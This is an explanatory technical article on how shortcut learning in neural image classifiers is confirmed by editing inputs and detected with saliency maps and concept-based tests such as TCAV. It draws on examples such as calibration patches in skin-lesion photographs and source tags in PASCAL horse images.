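# Detecting shortcut learning in neural classifiers with concept-level explanations, compared with saliency maps

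## What a shortcut is and how one is confirmed

Shortcut learning occurs when a neural network gets the right answer by using a feature that merely accompanies that answer instead of the feature its developers intended. Test scores can hide this because the test data usually contains the same feature. Researchers often use explanation methods to find such features. Saliency maps score each pixel of an image, or each moment of a recording, by its effect on a prediction. Researchers produce concept-level explanations by looking for recurring patterns inside the network.

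Skin-lesion photographs provide a well-measured example of a shortcut. In the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), many photographs show a colour calibration chart, an elliptical coloured patch, near the lesion. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, retrieved 19,298 benign and 2,506 malignant images from the archive. Patches appeared in 46% of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones. The researchers trained a standard network on these images and then digitally inserted patches into 361 malignant test photographs. The network labelled 88.6% of the test photographs malignant without the patch and 19.1% with it.

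The difference, 69.5%, is the share of all 361 lesions that switched from malignant to benign once a patch was present. The two detection rates imply that about 250 of the roughly 320 lesions first labelled malignant switched, or 78%, so the study's text is wrong to describe 69.5% as a share of the images first classified correctly. Later papers have also misreported the result. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) cites it as 68% of malignant cases missed when the patch is absent, but the network missed them when a patch was present.

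The network in this study is a classifier, a function that takes an input and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. Here the scores are two probabilities, malignant and benign, that add up to 1. Nauta and colleagues counted a photograph as malignant when its malignant probability was at least 0.4. The network is made of layers, each of which performs a simple computation on the numbers from the previous layer. They used the VGG16 design, which has 13 convolutional layers that respond to local patterns such as edges and textures, followed by 3 fully connected layers that combine those responses into class scores.

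An activation is the number that one unit of a layer produces for a particular input. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. A gradient measures how fast an output changes as the numbers it depends on change. If the gradient of the "benign" score with respect to a pixel is 0.02, brightening that pixel by a small amount d raises the score by about 0.02 × d. Gradients with respect to activations work the same way.

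Training adjusts the network until its scores fit the labels. The labels carry no information about which part of the photograph ought to matter.

### Shortcuts, context and ordinary error

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more demanding conditions, such as real-world use. In their toy example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when position no longer predicted shape, its accuracy fell to chance.

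Several rules fit those training pictures. A classifier could use shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Geirhos and colleagues sort such rules by the tests they pass. Answering "star" whenever a picture contains a white pixel fails even on the training pictures, because moons have white pixels too. An overfitted rule succeeds on the training pictures but fails on new ones from the same source. A shortcut succeeds on both and fails only on data that differ systematically from the training set, where the feature it relies on no longer predicts the label. The intended rule works on those data too.

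This ordering separates a shortcut from ordinary error. A classifier that overfits, or that mistakes a pale melanoma for a mole, loses accuracy on a normal test set, and its developers can see the loss. The patches caused no such loss in the skin-lesion network, which correctly labelled 99.9% of the benign test photographs that contained patches.

Unlike a shortcut, a spurious feature belongs to the data. It is an input feature that predicts the label but has no meaningful connection to the task. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hospital tag in a hand X-ray, which may predict the patient's age in the dataset but has no clinical bearing on it. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, and others arise from sampling. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations,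 and Confounders* (2024) gives an example of each: waterbirds appear more often on water, and a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. An artefact is a spurious feature introduced by data collection, such as a signature, a tag or a calibration patch.

According to the survey, a spurious correlation becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. Counting patches in the ISIC archive could therefore give reason to suspect that the network relies on them, but could not confirm it.

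Some correlations do no harm even when a model uses them. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tidal range and the brightness of the night. The moon drives both and neither causes the other, but the association is stable, so a model could predict tides reasonably well from moonlight. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) argues that even features whose link to the label changes between settings can add information that the stable features lack, and it proves conditions under which a model can use them safely.

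The pasture behind a cow is a harder case because it is real evidence about cows. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed that recognition systems found cows on Alpine pastures but missed or misclassified them on beaches. For one beach photograph, the top labels included "Water", "Beach" and "Seashore", but no cow. *Contextual Reliability* (2023) argues that a model should use the background when the object is ambiguous or partly hidden, as people do, and that a fixed division of features into spurious and non-spurious is often unrealistic.

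Suppose a classifier gives "cow" a probability of 0.97 on grass and 0.85 on sand. It relies partly on the grass but still answers "cow" without it, so it seems fair to call the grass context. If the probability on sand drops to 0.1, the classifier has taken a shortcut under the definition of Geirhos and colleagues. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) instead counts a spurious feature as harmful if it triggers the class when the object is absent, as a bird feeder can trigger "hummingbird". These criteria can disagree. A classifier that answers "cow" only when it detects both a cow and grass has taken a shortcut under the first criterion, because it misses a cow on sand, but the grass is not harmful under the second, because grass alone does not trigger "cow".

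Both criteria require someone to decide first what the classifier should do, for example that it should label a cow on a beach as a cow. The training data cannot settle this, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". If the task were to sort bird photographs by habitat, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. In medicine, the decision requires clinical knowledge. Brown, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) note in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* that sensitive patient attributes may have a causal link with disease, so a model that uses one is not necessarily taking a shortcut.

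In practice, researchers use looser criteria than these definitions. In a first sample of 65 papers, Bell and Wang found very few that relied on a formal causal definition of spuriousness. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed to generalise, would not be used by a human, or caused social or ethical harm. All four objections apply to the skin patches. The pasture cue fails to generalise to beach images, but people use it too, so the objection about human use does not apply.

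### Confirming reliance by changing the input

A classifier's reliance on a feature is how much its prediction changes when only that feature changes. Researchers can measure this without an explanation method. They add the feature to inputs that lack it, remove it from inputs that have it, or swap it for an alternative, then run the original and edited inputs through the same trained network and count the predictions that change.

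Nauta and colleagues tested removal as well as insertion. They masked the patches in benign test photographs and replaced them with skin using an inpainting network, which fills a hole in an image with plausible pixels. The prediction moved towards "malignant" in 99.7% of cases, by 0.27 on average, but crossed the threshold in only 21.1%, compared with 69.5% for insertion. This is most likely because removal leaves all the genuine signs of a benign lesion in place, whereas insertion sets the patch against the genuine signs of a malignant one, so a removal test alone would have made the shortcut's effect seem small.

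The Waterbirds dataset is convenient for swapping backgrounds because it consists of bird photographs on artificially chosen backgrounds. Le and colleagues trained a ResNet18 network on versions of the dataset with stronger and weaker correlations between bird type and background, then tested each trained network on the same birds against both land and water.

| Training birds on their usual background | Waterbirds correct, on water | Waterbirds correct, on land |
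|---|---|---|
| 50% (no correlation) | 83% | 84% |
| 95% | 91% | 46% |
| 100% | 94% | 22% |

The birds are identical across each row, so the gap comes from the background. *Noise or Signal* (2020) applied the same idea to general object recognition. Changing the background lowered average performance, and models could classify images fairly well from the background alone.

Editing an image can also change a network's output for reasons unrelated to a shortcut. For example, an inserted patch might cover something important. To check for this, Nauta and colleagues inpainted the same spot instead of inserting a patch, and the large drops did not occur. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on black, white and random-noise backgrounds, so a reader can see whether a result depends on one particular background.

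Nauta and colleagues also painted the patches out of the training photographs and retrained the network, so that it could not learn a correlation between patches and benign lesions. Inserting patches still flipped 33.5% of the malignant test photographs. The researchers suspect that the patched images were now so unlike the training data that predictions became unreliable. If so, part of the original network's 69.5% may also reflect disturbance from the inserted patches rather than a learned shortcut, and comparing the two networks gives better evidence than either figure alone.

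Baseline accuracy matters for the same reason. Le and colleagues repeated the insertion test on five newer networks, which recognised only 12% to 42% of malignant lesions with a patch inserted. ResNet18 recognised 37% with the patch but only 57% without it, so most of its misses with the patch had another cause.

Some features, such as a tumour's molecular traits, cannot be edited in isolation. Researchers can instead test a model within a subgroup whose members all share the trait. ecancer's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning rather than detecting true biology* reports that accuracy fell substantially when researchers did this, for example among high-grade breast cancers only. This is weaker evidence than an edit, because cases within a subgroup may be genuinely harder to tell apart. *Conditional Dependence Tests Reveal the Usage of ABCD Rule Features* (2021) instead uses statistical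 tests of whether a classifier uses a feature. The tests look for conditional dependence, an association that remains after accounting for other variables. It too found that skin-lesion classifiers used the coloured patches, along with the patient's age and skin colour.

Adebayo and colleagues condense the insertion test into a single number, the spurious score. Take a feature s and the class j that it accompanies in the training data. Among inputs that lack s and that the model assigns to some class other than j, the score is the share that moves to j once s is added:

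score = P( model assigns x + s to j | model assigns x to a class other than j )

Suppose a skin classifier receives 500 photographs without patches and labels 100 malignant and 400 benign. The score uses only the 100 labelled malignant, because the other 400 are already labelled benign. If adding a patch changes the label to benign for 60 of the 100, the score is 60/100, or 0.6. Dividing by all 500 would give 0.12 and make a strong dependence look weak. The true diagnoses are not used, because the score measures the model's behaviour, not its accuracy.

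In their experiments, Adebayo and colleagues classify a model as spurious if it scores above 0.85 and as normal if it scores below 0.1. On malignant photographs alone, the VGG16 network of Nauta and colleagues scores about 0.78, and the retrained version about 0.4. Both scores fall between the two thresholds, although the original network plainly learned a dangerous shortcut.

### Two kinds of explanation, and shortcuts nobody suspects

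All the editing tests require a feature that someone already suspects and can cut out or paste in. Nauta and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their method. Explanation methods are supposed to help earlier, when researchers have a trained network but no suspected features.

A saliency map, or attribution map, gives each pixel or timestep of one input a score for how much it affected the prediction. On a skin photograph, the high scores might fall on a coloured patch. The viewer can then see that the patch mattered, but has to guess whether its colour, edge or shape made the difference.

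Concept explanations use the network's activations on many inputs. A concept here is a recurring pattern that a person can try to name, and it is represented as a direction or region in those activations. In concept testing, a person chooses a concept beforehand, such as "coloured patch", supplies examples of it, and checks whether the network is sensitive to it. In concept extraction, an algorithm first finds recurring patterns in the activations, and a person then looks at examples of each pattern and tries to work out what they have in common.

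How much any of these methods can reveal depends on what the user already suspects. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis in X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. For her this is an unknown shortcut, but for a colleague who has read about hospital tags it is a known one. The colleague can pick out X-rays with tags and examine their saliency maps, or run a concept test for tags. The engineer may happen to look only at X-rays without a tag, whose saliency maps cannot highlight one.

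Unknown shortcuts are sometimes found by luck. Nauta and colleagues checked their inpainting on photographs without patches by masking random areas. In a few images the mask fell on the markings of a ruler, and the predicted probability of "malignant" dropped. Rulers appear more often beside malignant lesions in the archive, so the network may have been using them too.

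## What a saliency map shows about a shortcut

A saliency map scores every pixel of a photograph, so finding artefacts like the rulers depends less on luck. Researchers compute the scores with several methods, and an artefact that stands out under one can disappear under another.

### Four ways of computing the scores

The plain gradient method computes the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel of one photograph. A colour pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and therefore three gradients, which the method combines into one number:

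saliency of a pixel = √( g_red² + g_green² + g_blue² )

Gradients of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.02 give a saliency of 0.03. Repeating this calculation for every pixel produces the map, which software usually displays as a heatmap.

How sensitive a score is to a pixel differs from how much the pixel contributed to the score. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) draw this distinction in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, and in their preprint they illustrate it with a network trained to play Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The gradient maps highlighted the area around the ball more than the ball itself, because they marked where a ball would have changed the network's output most.

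Gradients also vanish once a feature is strong enough. Suppose a "horse" score rises by 1 as a tag's contrast goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At a contrast of 2 the gradient is zero, so the map leaves the tag blank, even though removing the tag would lower the score by 1.

Integrated gradients avoid this problem by starting from a baseline image b, often a black one, and fading it gradually into the real image x. The method averages each gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in the pixel value:

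IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f/∂x_i at the image b + t(x − b) ] dt

Here f is the class score, i is one pixel value, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. In the tag example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5. The contrast changes by 2, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is what the tag adds to the score. The attributions for the whole image add up to f(x) − f(b). With a black baseline, however, x_i − b_i is zero for a black pixel, so a solid black marking can never appear on the map.

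Grad-CAM uses the activations of a late convolutional layer instead of the pixels. These activations form a stack of small grids, called channels, and each channel shows where one pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score with respect to the channel's cells. It then adds the weighted channels together, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. In a standard ResNet with images 224 pixels wide, each grid in the last convolutional layer has only 7 by 7 cells, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. A small tag therefore appears as a blurred patch that may also cover part of the object beside it.

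Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and divides it among the units of the previous layer, then among the units of the layer before that, until it reaches the pixels. Each unit passes its share back in proportion to what its inputs contributed:

R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_k z_kj ) × R_j

R_j is the relevance of unit j, and z_ij is unit i's contribution to unit j. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to the class score. Variants of LRP differ in how they treat negative contributions and sums of contributions close to zero.

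### A tag in the corner of a photograph

The best-known shortcut found with a saliency map comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to two models that scored well on it, a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, which is an older kind of model that summarises small patches of an image statistically. On horse photographs, the neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag, and nobody had noticed this for almost a decade.

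The researchers then cut the tag out of the photographs, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" decision but left the neural network's almost unchanged. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

A saliency map suited this artefact well because the tag was small, nothing else of interest was in that corner of the image, and anyone who looked there could read it.

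Even so, the map alone would have been weak evidence. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark, so it helped predict the label. In the second, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it did not help predict the label. In the third, no training picture had it. They then compared maps from five saliency methods, including integrated gradients and two variants of LRP, on the same test pictures.

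Pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance under all three conditions. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative during training explained only 2% to 3%. An edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, produced similar maps.

The networks themselves behaved differently. Clark and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. For networks trained with the informative watermark, AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the animal. For networks trained with the uninformative watermark, it stayed at about 0.89 whether or not the test pictures had watermarks. These networks may still have used the watermark harmlessly,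 by subtracting its effect from the pixels underneath. Removing this harmless use would be a mistake, but a reader of the map cannot distinguish it from a shortcut.

The colour encoding also affected the saliency maps. When Clark and colleagues reversed it, so that dark pixels had high values, the networks classified equally well. But in the networks that had seen watermarks in training, integrated gradients now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area in images without one. This is probably because, with a baseline of zeros, the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, which favours pixels with high values.

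Visual prominence alone cannot explain why the map highlighted the horse tag, because the two models' maps differed on the same dataset. But those were different kinds of model and needed different LRP rules, so the comparison is less controlled than Clark and colleagues'. The map was useful because it drew attention to the corner, and cutting and pasting the tag then showed that the classifier relied on it.

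### Where the network looks and what it uses there

A reader can easily work out what the highlighted pixels have in common when the shortcut is a tag, but will find it much harder when the shortcut is a feature that occupies the same pixels as the object.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), summarising earlier work, reports that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classify objects mainly by texture, while people rely on shape. Suppose such a network recognises a leopard by its spots alone. A saliency map that highlights the animal's body would not reveal this, because the map would look much the same if the network used the outline of the body or the colour of the fur.

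In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) built a test in which they knew where a saliency map should point. They took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that nothing about the birds predicted the label. They then altered part of every image in one of the new classes by blurring it, changing its brightness, shifting its hue, or adding noise or a watermark. They trained 100 networks this way, and 70% exceeded 95% test accuracy, which they could do only by using the alteration.

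A correct map for these networks should put nearly all its attribution inside the altered area, but none of the five methods did so consistently. SHAP, which estimates what each part of an image contributes by averaging over many combinations of present and absent parts, performed best. On average, it put 69% of the attribution inside altered areas that covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from a random map. Even a perfect score would not show whether the network had used the blur, the brightness or the hue, since all three can affect the same pixels.

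If the alteration covers the whole image, the location of the attribution is uninformative because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, every possible map has 100% of its attribution inside the altered area. Blur from a particular camera and brightness from a particular scanner are shortcuts of this kind.

One way around this is to score something other than location. Clark and colleagues trained networks on 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, after darkening half of the animal pictures and lightening half of the vehicle pictures. The networks' AUROC was 0.97 on similar pictures but 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the class, so they had learned a shortcut. The researchers then divided each picture into hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue, and measured lightness's share of the importance.

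For four of the five methods, the lightness share mainly followed the brightness of the test picture, even in networks trained without any change to the lighting. Deconvolution, which passes a signal backwards through the network to reconstruct the pattern behind an activation, was the exception. Its lightness share rose for both darkened and lightened pictures, but only in networks that had learned the shortcut. A saliency method can therefore sometimes identify what the network uses, but only after someone has suspected lightness and separated it from the other channels.

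Networks can predict a patient's sex from chest X-rays or brain scans using signs that people cannot see, as Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) note in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. A doctor who looked at the area a saliency map highlighted might therefore find nothing unusual there. Some audio signals, such as a steady hum, are readable only as frequencies.

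*Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) repeats an earlier claim that saliency maps can explain only spatial shortcuts, such as source tags. The deconvolution result suggests that the claim is slightly too strong for saliency methods in general, but the claim fits the usual practice of looking at a heatmap laid over a photograph.

### When few images carry the artefact

If a share p of the images carry an artefact and a reviewer looks at n saliency maps chosen at random, the chance that none of those maps comes from an image with the artefact is (1 − p)^n. For an artefact on 2% of images, this chance is about 36% with 50 maps and about 2% with 200. The reviewer needs 149 maps to have a 95% chance of seeing an image with the artefact at least once.

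Seeing the artefact once may not be enough, because a single bright corner looks like noise. The reviewer would expect to see it in four of 200 maps, but there is a 24% chance of seeing it in fewer than three. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) points out that maps also fail to show some shortcuts the model uses. If only half the affected maps highlighted the artefact, the chance of missing it completely in 200 maps would rise from 2% to 13%.

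Looking at one class at a time makes a shortcut like this easier to find. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag, so ten random horse maps would have only an 11% chance of including no tagged photograph. If horses made up a twentieth of the whole dataset, the tag would be on 1% of all images, and 50 maps drawn from the whole dataset would include no tagged photograph 61% of the time.

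### Pooling many maps

Computing a saliency map for every image removes the risk of drawing an unrepresentative sample, but it is then hard to summarise thousands of maps without averaging away a pattern that occurs in only a few.

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) for this purpose. It computes LRP maps for all the images of a class and shrinks them to the same small size. Spectral clustering then links similar maps into a network and uses the network's eigenvalues to find groups. A large gap between successive eigenvalues indicates well-separated groups, which helps researchers choose which classes to inspect. A person then examines a few maps from each group and works out what they share.

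SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's saliency maps for horse images into four groups. The maps in one group highlighted the horse and rider, and those in another highlighted wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. The maps in the remaining two groups highlighted the source tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide photographs in the other.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the aeroplane class. The neural network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of the photographs. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Padding the pictures differently strongly affected the network's output. This is better evidence for pooling than the horse tag, because the researchers had missed this shortcut when they inspected individual maps from all 20 classes by eye.

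SpRAy compares maps by position, so it can separate examples of the same feature that lie in different places, as the two groups for a single kind of tag show. Hinns and Martens expect a watermark that moves between corners to produce a separate group for each position. That would make a rare artefact harder to find, because each group would contain only some of the affected images.

Their alternative, the Segment Attribution Table, groups pixels by name. A segmentation model, which outlines objects and parts of objects, first marks regions such as "eyes", "mane" and "watermark" in each image. The method then averages the saliency within each region:

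mean saliency of a segment = sum of its pixels' scores / number of its pixels

A watermark of 2,000 pixels with a total score of 40 has a mean of 0.02 per pixel. A horse's body of 60,000 pixels has a larger total, 300, but a mean of 0.005. The method takes the absolute value of each mean, ranks the segments within each image, and averages the means or ranks over many images. One version averages only over images in which the segmentation model found the segment, so a rare watermark keeps its high score. Another counts a missing segment as zero, which lowers the ranking of rare features.

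Hinns and Martens tested the tables on photographs of horses and zebras. They placed watermarks in random corners of some of the zebra training images, varied the proportion of those images with watermarks, and trained a network for each proportion. They prompted the segmentation model for 12 named parts, including "watermark". They computed the tables on test images that all had watermarks, and compared the networks' accuracy on test images with and without watermarks.

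The watermark began to stand out in the tables when about 15% of the zebra training images carried it. Accuracy on the two test sets differed little until the proportion passed 25%. At that point the watermark's average rank was about 2.3 and the difference in accuracy was 3.6 percentage points. As watermarks became more common, the rank reached 1.5 and the difference grew to 50 points. By then the network classified every image with a watermark as a zebra and every image without one as a horse.

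This experiment partly answers Clark and colleagues, because the watermark's rank changed with the training data while the test images stayed the same. It is less relevant to the problem of rare artefacts, because the watermark was rare only in training and appeared in every image used for the tables. Its name was also on the list from the start, so the experiment shows that the tables can measure a known shortcut but doesn't show that they would reveal an unknown one.

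A more realistic test used photographs of people climbing, diving, fishing and doing three other activities. In the training set, each activity had a typical setting, such as rock walls for climbing. Hinns and Martens compared a network trained on these photographs with one whose training set also included some unusual settings. For the three activities they report, the second network gave more importance to the person and generally less to rock, water and sea. But the person was the most important segment in only one of the six tables, so even the less biased network depended heavily on the background.

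Cluster analysis can also separate evidence for the intended task from evidence for a shortcut. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model Bias* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing three networks. The first is the network under examination. The second, a reference network, learns the same task from data in which the suspected attribute no longer predicts the label. The third, an attribute network, learns to predict the attribute, such as the patient's sex.

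For each image, the method divides the three saliency maps into a grid and ranks the cells of each map by average saliency. It then uses linear regression to remove from the examined and attribute networks' ranks whatever the reference network's ranks can predict. It standardises the remainders and multiplies the two for each cell. Remainders of 1.5 and 2 give the cell a shortcut contribution of 3, while 1.5 and −2 give −3, which the method replaces with zero. The resulting map shows where the examined network and the attribute network agree more than the shared task would explain.

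A cell in these maps can get a high contribution because both networks gave it less importance than expected, since remainders of −1.5 and −2 also multiply to 3. Achara and colleagues warn that the contribution therefore does not measure how important a region is to the network.

The method makes a second map of the evidence that the examined network shares with the reference network, joins the two maps, and groups the images by recurring pattern, normally into eight groups. The researchers' earlier method, OSCAR, combined all the images into one summary, so it could hide a pattern that affected only some of them.

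To test the groups, Achara and colleagues trained networks on five datasets in which the label correlated strongly with an attribute. In CelebA, a collection of face photographs, 90% of the blond people in the training set were women. They estimated each group's error rate on half of a balanced test set, used these rates to rank the images in the other half, and inspected the riskiest 20%. A random 20% of the images would contain about 20% of the errors. The table gives the results for two kinds of network, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

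| Dataset and task | Attribute linked to the label | Errors found, ResNet50 | Errors found, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, hair colour | Gender | 59.3% | 63.5% |
| CheXpert, fluid around the lungs | Sex | 40.2% | 57.1% |
| Waterbirds, bird type | Background | 73.8% | 48.1% |
| Camelyon17, tumour tissue | Medical centre | 46.2% | 43.4% |
| ISIC2019, melanoma | Source of the image | 31.5% | 40.2% |

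The groups help a reviewer find errors, but an error on an image in a risky group may not come from the shortcut. Masking image regions tests this more directly. With ResNet50 on Waterbirds, masking the regions that the group maps linked to the task lowered accuracy by 26.5 percentage points, while masking those linked to the shortcut raised it by 1.3. But on Camelyon17, masking the shortcut regions lowered accuracy by 4.1 points and widened the gap between the best and worst subgroups by 9.7 points. Differences between medical centres can affect the staining and colour of an entire image, so there may be no separate shortcut region to mask. Weakening the shortcut regions inside the network also did not reliably narrow the gap on Camelyon17 or ISIC2019.

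The method also needs a suspected attribute, labels for it, and two extra networks. It can show a reviewer several ways a known attribute affects predictions, including ways that occur in only some images, but it cannot reveal an attribute nobody has thought of.

### Whether a named segment is a concept

A Segment Attribution Table combines scores from an ordinary saliency map with names from a segmentation model that has no access to the classifier. Renaming "watermark" as "white lettering" would not change any number in the table, provided the outlines stayed the same. Hinns and Martens describe their segments as concepts that the model relies on, but the table does not involve finding a direction or region in the network's activations, as concept testing and concept extraction do.

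The tables are therefore still a saliency method, but they share a limitation with concept testing, because in these experiments someone had to choose the names in advance. They solve the problem of position, because they count a watermark as the same thing in any corner. But a high score for "watermark" doesn't show whether the network responds to the lettering, the brightness or the sharp edges, or whether it would respond the same way to the same lettering on a shop sign.

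## Testing whether a classifier uses a concept named in advance

The standard way to test for a concept is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It uses the activations of an existing network and requires no retraining.

### From example pictures to a score

To test whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. The striped pictures need not come from the training data, and Kim and colleagues used only 30 images per concept from a search engine in one of their tests. The analyst runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one layer, so each photograph becomes a point in that layer's activation space.

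A linear classifier then learns a flat boundary that separates most of the striped points from most of the random points. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped side.

The next step is to find out whether the "zebra" score rises when the activations of a zebra photograph move slightly along v. Let f(x) be the activations for photograph x, and let h be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the "zebra" score. The sensitivity is the directional derivative:

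S(x) = lim(ε→0) [ h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x)) ] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

∇h is the list of gradients of the score with respect to the activations. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. For a layer with three units, gradients of (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8, 0) give a sensitivity of 0.30 − 0.16 + 0 = 0.14. This is positive, so moving the activations towards "striped" would raise the "zebra" score for this photograph.

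The TCAV score summarises the whole class:

TCAV score = number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0 / number of zebra photographs

If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.8. A score near 1 means the concept usually pushes the prediction towards the class, a score near 0 usually means it pushes the prediction away, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

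Even two random sets of pictures produce a vector, so a single high score is weak evidence. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random photographs, typically 500 times, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test. In the results that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept.

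A very small effect can pass the t-test if it is consistent across runs. If 500 scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is 0.1/√500, or about 0.0045. The average is then more than four standard errors from 0.5, even though stripes raise the class score in only about 52% of the photographs. All the runs also use the same striped photographs, so a peculiarity of those photographs affects every score, and repeating the test with them cannot reveal it.

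Testing many concepts also makes false alarms more likely. Kim and colleagues lower the significance threshold from the usual 0.05 to 0.025 to correct for testing two hypotheses. At that threshold, an analyst who tests 40 concepts that the network does not use should still expect one false alarm on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 64%.

The score also does not reflect the size of each sensitivity. A concept that raises the "zebra" score slightly in every photograph gets a TCAV score of 1, while one that raises it sharply in 40% of photographs and lowers it slightly in the rest gets 0.4. A rare but powerful artefact could therefore look like evidence against the class. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a different summary could include size.

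### Two models with the same saliency map

An image with two grey pixels, x1 and x2, shows what a concept direction can add to a saliency map. Model A computes x1 − x2, the contrast between the pixels, while model B computes x1 + x2, their overall brightness. If brightness is an artefact of one hospital's scanner, only model B has learned the shortcut.

| | Model A: x1 − x2 | Model B: x1 + x2 |
|---|---|---|
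| Gradient | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Absolute saliency map | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Derivative along brightness | 0 | 1.41 |

Brightening both pixels equally moves the input in the direction (1, 1)/√2, which has length 1. The derivative in this direction is 1/√2 − 1/√2 = 0 for model A and 1/√2 + 1/√2 ≈ 1.41 for model B. The absolute saliency maps are identical because both models depend equally on both pixels.

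The signed gradients, (1, −1) and (1, 1), also distinguish the two models. The signs are much harder to read in a real photograph, because a 224 × 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 gradients and many saliency maps discard their signs, as the square-root formula for the plain gradient does.

Keeping the signs would help less than the small example suggests. A positive sign means only that a higher pixel value would raise the score. If a network responds to ruler markings of any colour, dark markings on pale skin and white markings on dark skin can produce opposite signs. On a zebra, the signs may alternate from stripe to stripe and reverse when the animal moves one stripe's width. To judge the effect of "stripes", a viewer would have to add up thousands of positive and negative values, each with the right weight.

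A concept vector specifies those proportions. TCAV also applies it to a layer's activations instead of the pixels, because stripes in different places and colours don't share a single direction in pixel space. In a suitable layer, these stripes may activate many of the same units.

### Choosing the concept and the examples

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, another image classifier. "Red" mattered for fire engines, as expected. "Female" was highly relevant to aprons, and "arms" was more important for dumbbells than the other concepts tested. These look like shortcuts, but in each case someone had to think of the concept before testing it. The dumbbell test followed earlier work in which pictures generated from what a network had learned about dumbbells included an arm holding one. The engineer who doesn't know about hospital tags would have no reason to collect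 examples of them.

If a suspected artefact is easy to paste in or cut out, editing the input is a more direct test than TCAV. TCAV is more useful when examples of a concept are easy to collect but the concept is hard to edit, such as a person's gender or a style of photography. The collected examples usually share other features too. X-rays with tags from one hospital may also come from the same scanner, in which case the concept vector can represent both the tag and the scanner.

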